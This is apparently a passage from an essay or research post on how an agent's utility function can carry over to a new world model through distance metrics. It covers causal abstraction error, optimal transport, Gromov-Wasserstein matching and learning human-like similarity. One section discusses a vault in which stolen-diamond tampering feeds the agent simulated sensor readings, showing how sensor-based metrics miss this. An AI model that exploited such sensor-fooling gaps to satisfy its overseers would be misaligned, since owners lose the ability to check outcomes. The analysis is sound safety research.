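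An accurate detailed model doesn't guarantee an equally accurate coarse one. Suppose the coarse model is an exact abstraction of the detailed model, whose predictions are within α of the truth by the metric on detailed states. Beckers and colleagues prove that the coarse model is then within k · α of the truth, where k is the largest ratio of coarse distance to detailed distance between what the detailed model predicts and what happens. They point out that the two distances "may be unrelated", so k can be any size.

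For example, suppose the detailed metric is the physical distance between kitchens and the coarse metric is the hazard distance. Then k is 1000 for a detailed model that misses the gas, and 0.1 for one that misses the rearranged furniture. No such factor appears if one abstracts exactly first and then approximates, because the coarse metric then measures the whole error.

### Distances that nobody seems to have chosen

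Some ways of comparing causal models appear not to need a metric on states. One, which Beckers and colleagues discuss, counts the pairs of variables for which intervening on the first affects the second differently in the two models. This count has the same weakness as the discrete metric, because it treats a prediction of 99 surviving seedlings and a prediction of none as equally wrong when the truth is 100.

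Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two distributions outcome by outcome and so needs no ground metric. In their example, a laboratory wants to simplify its model of smoking and lung cancer. A model linking smoking to a health index has an error of about 0.385. A model with a single variable has an error of 0 because it has no predictions about interventions to get wrong, but it also contains no useful information. Zennaro and colleagues therefore propose four error measures for different tasks. One tests whether both models lead to the same coarse prediction, and another measures how much of the detailed prediction one can recover after going through the coarse model. The modeller has to know what the model is for to pick one.

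Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, learn the map τ from data by transporting probability from the states of a detailed model to those of a coarse one. Transport needs a cost for each pair of states, and ordinary distances don't apply because the two models have different variables, so they build the cost from interventions. Each intervention on the detailed model corresponds to one on the coarse model, and a state is compatible with an intervention if it has the values that the intervention sets. The cost of moving from a detailed state to a coarse one is the number of these intervention pairs in which at least one state is incompatible with its own model's intervention.

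Suppose the detailed model has smoking, tar and cancer, the coarse model has only smoking and cancer, and the two interventions are forcing people to smoke and stopping them from smoking. Moving a smoker with cancer to "smoker with cancer" costs 2 − 1 = 1, and so does moving that person to "smoker without cancer". Moving the person to "non-smoker with cancer" costs 2. Because no intervention sets cancer directly, the cost is the same whether or not the match preserves cancer status, so other parts of the method have to make that distinction.

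Felekis and colleagues compared this cost with the Hamming distance, which counts differing values. They tested each learned map on an intervention left out of the learning. In a smoking example with a varied set of interventions, their cost gave an average error of 0.010, compared with 0.087 for the Hamming distance. Their cost did worse than the Hamming distance in a version with only two interventions (0.249 compared with 0.229) and on battery manufacturing data (0.379 compared with 0.220). They attribute both of these results to having too few interventions. Their method also requires someone to specify in advance which coarse intervention corresponds to each detailed one. The cost doesn't include preferences explicitly, but it reflects what people chose to intervene on, which may differ from what they care about.

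Gromov-Wasserstein matching avoids distances between the two models altogether. It compares distances inside one space with distances inside the other. If D(i, j) is the distance between items i and j in the first space and D′(k, l) is the distance between items k and l in the second, it looks for the transport plan Γ that minimises

Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² · Γ(i, k) · Γ(j, l), summing over all i, j, k and l.

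The plan is good if it sends pairs that are close in one space to pairs that are close in the other. Nobody has to say in advance which item corresponds to which.

Kawakita and colleagues (2023, published in 2024), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, tried this on 93 colours. They had 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rate how different the two colours in a pair looked. They also asked the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs from the colours' numerical codes. The table compares each set of ratings, and a standard formula for colour difference, with the ratings of people with typical vision. The last column gives the percentage of colours that the method matched with themselves, where chance is 1.08%.

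| Source of distances | Correlation with typical vision | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB colour formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's result shows that the distances within two spaces can sometimes be enough to find the correspondence between them. The LAB formula did worse than GPT-3.5 despite its higher correlation, so a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee a good match. The group with colour blindness shows that the method relies on both sides having nearly the same distances. They looked at the same colours but judged the differences between them differently.

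Gromov-Wasserstein matching needs no metric between the two models, but it does need one within each, and the two can disagree. Suppose the old model uses the hazard distance and the new one the physical distance, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The kitchen with the gas on is then far from the other two in the old model, while the rearranged kitchen is far from the other two in the new one. Matching every kitchen with itself gives a total mismatch of about 0.44, while matching the old kitchen with the gas on to the new rearranged one gives about 0.00002. The method would therefore choose the second match and give the rearranged kitchen a utility of −100 and the one with the gas on a utility of 0 or −1.

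### An empty vault that looks full

The agent's old and new world models predict the same sensors, so another option is to build the distance from those predictions. For an agent guarding a diamond in a vault, the distance between a state in the old model and a state in the new one could be the largest difference in the probability of any future sequence of readings, under any course of action. This distance doesn't depend on the agent's preferences or on how the states are named.

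Suppose a thief takes the diamond and connects the agent's camera and motors to a computer that simulates the full vault using the old model. Whatever the agent does, it gets the readings that the old model predicts for a full vault. A distance built from predicted readings is therefore zero between the empty vault and the full one, so every utility with a finite Lipschitz constant gives them the same value. De Blanc's method would also match the two vaults, because it compares how states behave and what sensors show. He rejected utilities over sensor readings because readings are only a proxy, but a distance built from predicted readings has the same problem.

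One reply is that the distance is zero only if the simulation stays perfect forever. If a guard might unplug the computer, the predictions differ and the distance is more than zero, but it may be very small. If the simulation has a 1 in 1000 chance of failing, the distance is at most 0.001. If the owner loses 100 when the diamond disappears, the owner's value function then has a Lipschitz constant of at least 100,000, which makes the guarantee useless.

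Another reply is that the agent could learn to recognise the steps that lead to a simulated vault, even if it can't recognise the vault itself. This might work for clumsy tampering. But if the early steps also look harmless to people, the agent can't tell from its predictions that they are dangerous either.

Including rewards in the distance would separate the two vaults. *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (Anwer, López-Rubio and colleagues, 2025) studies metrics of this kind, which combine differences in reward with differences in where states lead. But defining such a metric requires the reward that the metric was supposed to help carry over.

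### Human-like similarity as a starting point

If no neutral distance is available, one based on people's judgments may still be useful. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether an agent learns people's values faster when its similarity judgments resemble theirs. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions. Of 400 participants, 200 rated how similar pairs of actions were, and the other 200 each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, honesty, fairness, popularity and difficulty.

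The agent used a fixed table of similarities from one of 20 language models and learned only the values. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose among ten actions and received the average human rating of its choice, plus noise. It predicted an action's value from its experience with similar actions. It could try only 25 of the actions during learning, and Wynn and colleagues then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

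Agents with more human-like similarities generally did better on the new actions. The correlation between how human-like a model's similarities were and the agent's average score was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.23 for enjoyability, but −0.24 for difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities. The models' similarities were not very human-like to begin with, and their correlations with human judgements ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. When the researchers gradually blended the models' similarities with the human ones, performance improved for every model.

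The similarities between tried and untried actions mattered most. For morality, the agents' scores had a correlation of 0.77 with how human-like those similarities were, and 0.50 with how human-like the similarities among the tried actions were. This fits a mathematical argument that Wynn and colleagues give beforehand. The result is a problem for anyone changing world models, because the distances between old cases and new ones are the ones that are hard to get.

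A control experiment replaced the human similarities with similarities based on the character count of each description. On new actions, the agent with human similarities had an average morality score of 71.3 and chose an action rated below 50 about 18 times in 1,000. The agent with length-based similarities scored 51.6 and chose such actions 438 times in 1,000. When the agents were rewarded for length instead, the length-based agent did better during learning (80.4 against 70.2), but not on new actions, where the result varied a lot depending on which actions it had tried. Human similarities therefore suit human values but aren't necessarily the best for other goals.

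It isn't clear why the similarity ratings suit human values. The participants compared actions such as stealing and helping, so they may have judged similarity partly by whether the actions were right or wrong. If so, the ratings already contained some of the values the agent was supposed to learn. The ratings were also averages over English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the experiment doesn't show whose ratings to use when people disagree.

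### Checking a metric before relying on it

A practitioner who has to choose a metric can at least write it down, including the weights, the unit, the list of outcomes and any map τ that merges outcomes, so that others can object to a particular choice. For example, someone who reads that the greenhouse model leaves out the orchid can object before the heater fails.

The next step is to test the metric on pairs of outcomes whose difference in value people already know, dividing each difference by the distance between the outcomes. Ratios that vary as widely as the kitchen owner's did under the physical distance suggest that the metric is a poor fit. The largest ratio in the test is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the choice of pairs matters. Random pairs will mostly miss cases like the gas knob. It is better to ask people which small changes would be disasters, and to include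 a case like the simulated vault.

A metric that passes can give a range for the utility of each new state instead of a single number. Suppose the constant is 1, so the utilities of two states differ by at most the distance between them. A safe kitchen has utility 0, and a kitchen with the gas on has utility −100. If a kitchen on fire is at distance 150 from the safe kitchen and 90 from the one with the gas on, its utility must be between −150 and −10. The old values only loosely constrain the utility of the new state when the range is this wide, so the agent should ask somebody before acting.

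When people disagree, it helps to keep their metrics separate. Of the two kitchen models compared earlier, the owner loses less by trusting the one that misses the furniture. The blind cook should trust the one that misses the gas, because the cook then loses 5 instead of 10. The combined metric that protects both of them gives the same errors as the cook's metric, so anyone using it would choose the cook's model without learning that the owner would choose the other.
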